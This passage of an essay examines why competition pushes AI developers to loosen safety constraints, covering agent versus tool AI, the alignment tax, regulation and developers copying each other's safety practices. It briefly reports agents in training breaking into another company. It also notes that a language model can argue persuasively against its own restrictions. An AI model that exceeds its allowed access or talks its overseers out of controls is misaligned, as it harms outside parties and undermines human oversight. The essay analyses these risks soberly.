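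In his influential 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that competition would lead companies and countries to abandon proposals to build only tool AIs, which answer questions and leave all action to humans. He expected agent AIs, which act for themselves, to outcompete tool AIs for two reasons. Agents are more useful because they don't have to wait for a person to approve and carry out each step. They can also become more intelligent because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which outside tools to use.

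Developers have since moved from chatbots to agents, as he predicted, and many users of coding agents have turned off the prompts that slow them down. But his argument applies best to restrictions that put a slow human between the system and its work. A sandbox that contains everything a task needs may hardly slow an agent. An unrestricted agent can also be worse for its owner, as OpenAI found when it had to stop training after its agents broke into another company.

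Writers on AI safety use the term "alignment tax" when discussing a more general version of the problem. The tax is the extra money and time spent, or the performance given up, to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. A developer that accepts the tax may lose to one that doesn't. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes between lowering the tax and persuading developers to accept it.

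Experiments suggest that the alignment tax is sometimes small. In 2022 OpenAI found that training a model to follow instructions made it worse at some standard tests, but mixing in some of its original training data reduced the loss. In the same year Anthropic found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the scores of small models but raised those of larger ones. Customers want a helpful model, so developers have a commercial reason to pay for that training. But fewer customers will pay for monitoring that mainly protects other people. As in the worked example of the administrator, a precaution can be worthwhile overall but not for the person who has to take it.

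One of the two main replies to the argument from competition is to make the constraints compulsory. Williams and Freund say that if competition prevents Anthropic from acting alone, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) has since outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the pace of development. A national law would still not bind foreign competitors, and Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

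The other reply is that developers also compete to look responsible. Amodei says, without giving figures, that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's after it published the first, which fits his account, though some may have been preparing for regulation. Companies can also copy each other in loosening safety practices, which is why Williams and Freund worry about the revision in February. Amodei also concedes that a developer has the most influence when it leads, but that its lead speeds up the whole field.

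### Limits of the analogy

The comparison between AI developers and administrators is weak in several ways. Millions of people administer computers, so their habits average out, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and one chief executive's beliefs can change the outcome. Administrators can usually disable SELinux legally, but some loosening of AI constraints may become illegal, because California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A hijacked web server mostly harms one organisation and its customers, while the worst AI accidents could harm everyone, including the people who loosened the controls. That gives developers a selfish reason for caution, but they may not get to learn from such an accident. A language model, unlike a web server confined by SELinux, can also produce arguments that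 a restriction is a false denial. Those arguments may be right, and the people who decide may find it hard to tell sound ones from merely persuasive ones.
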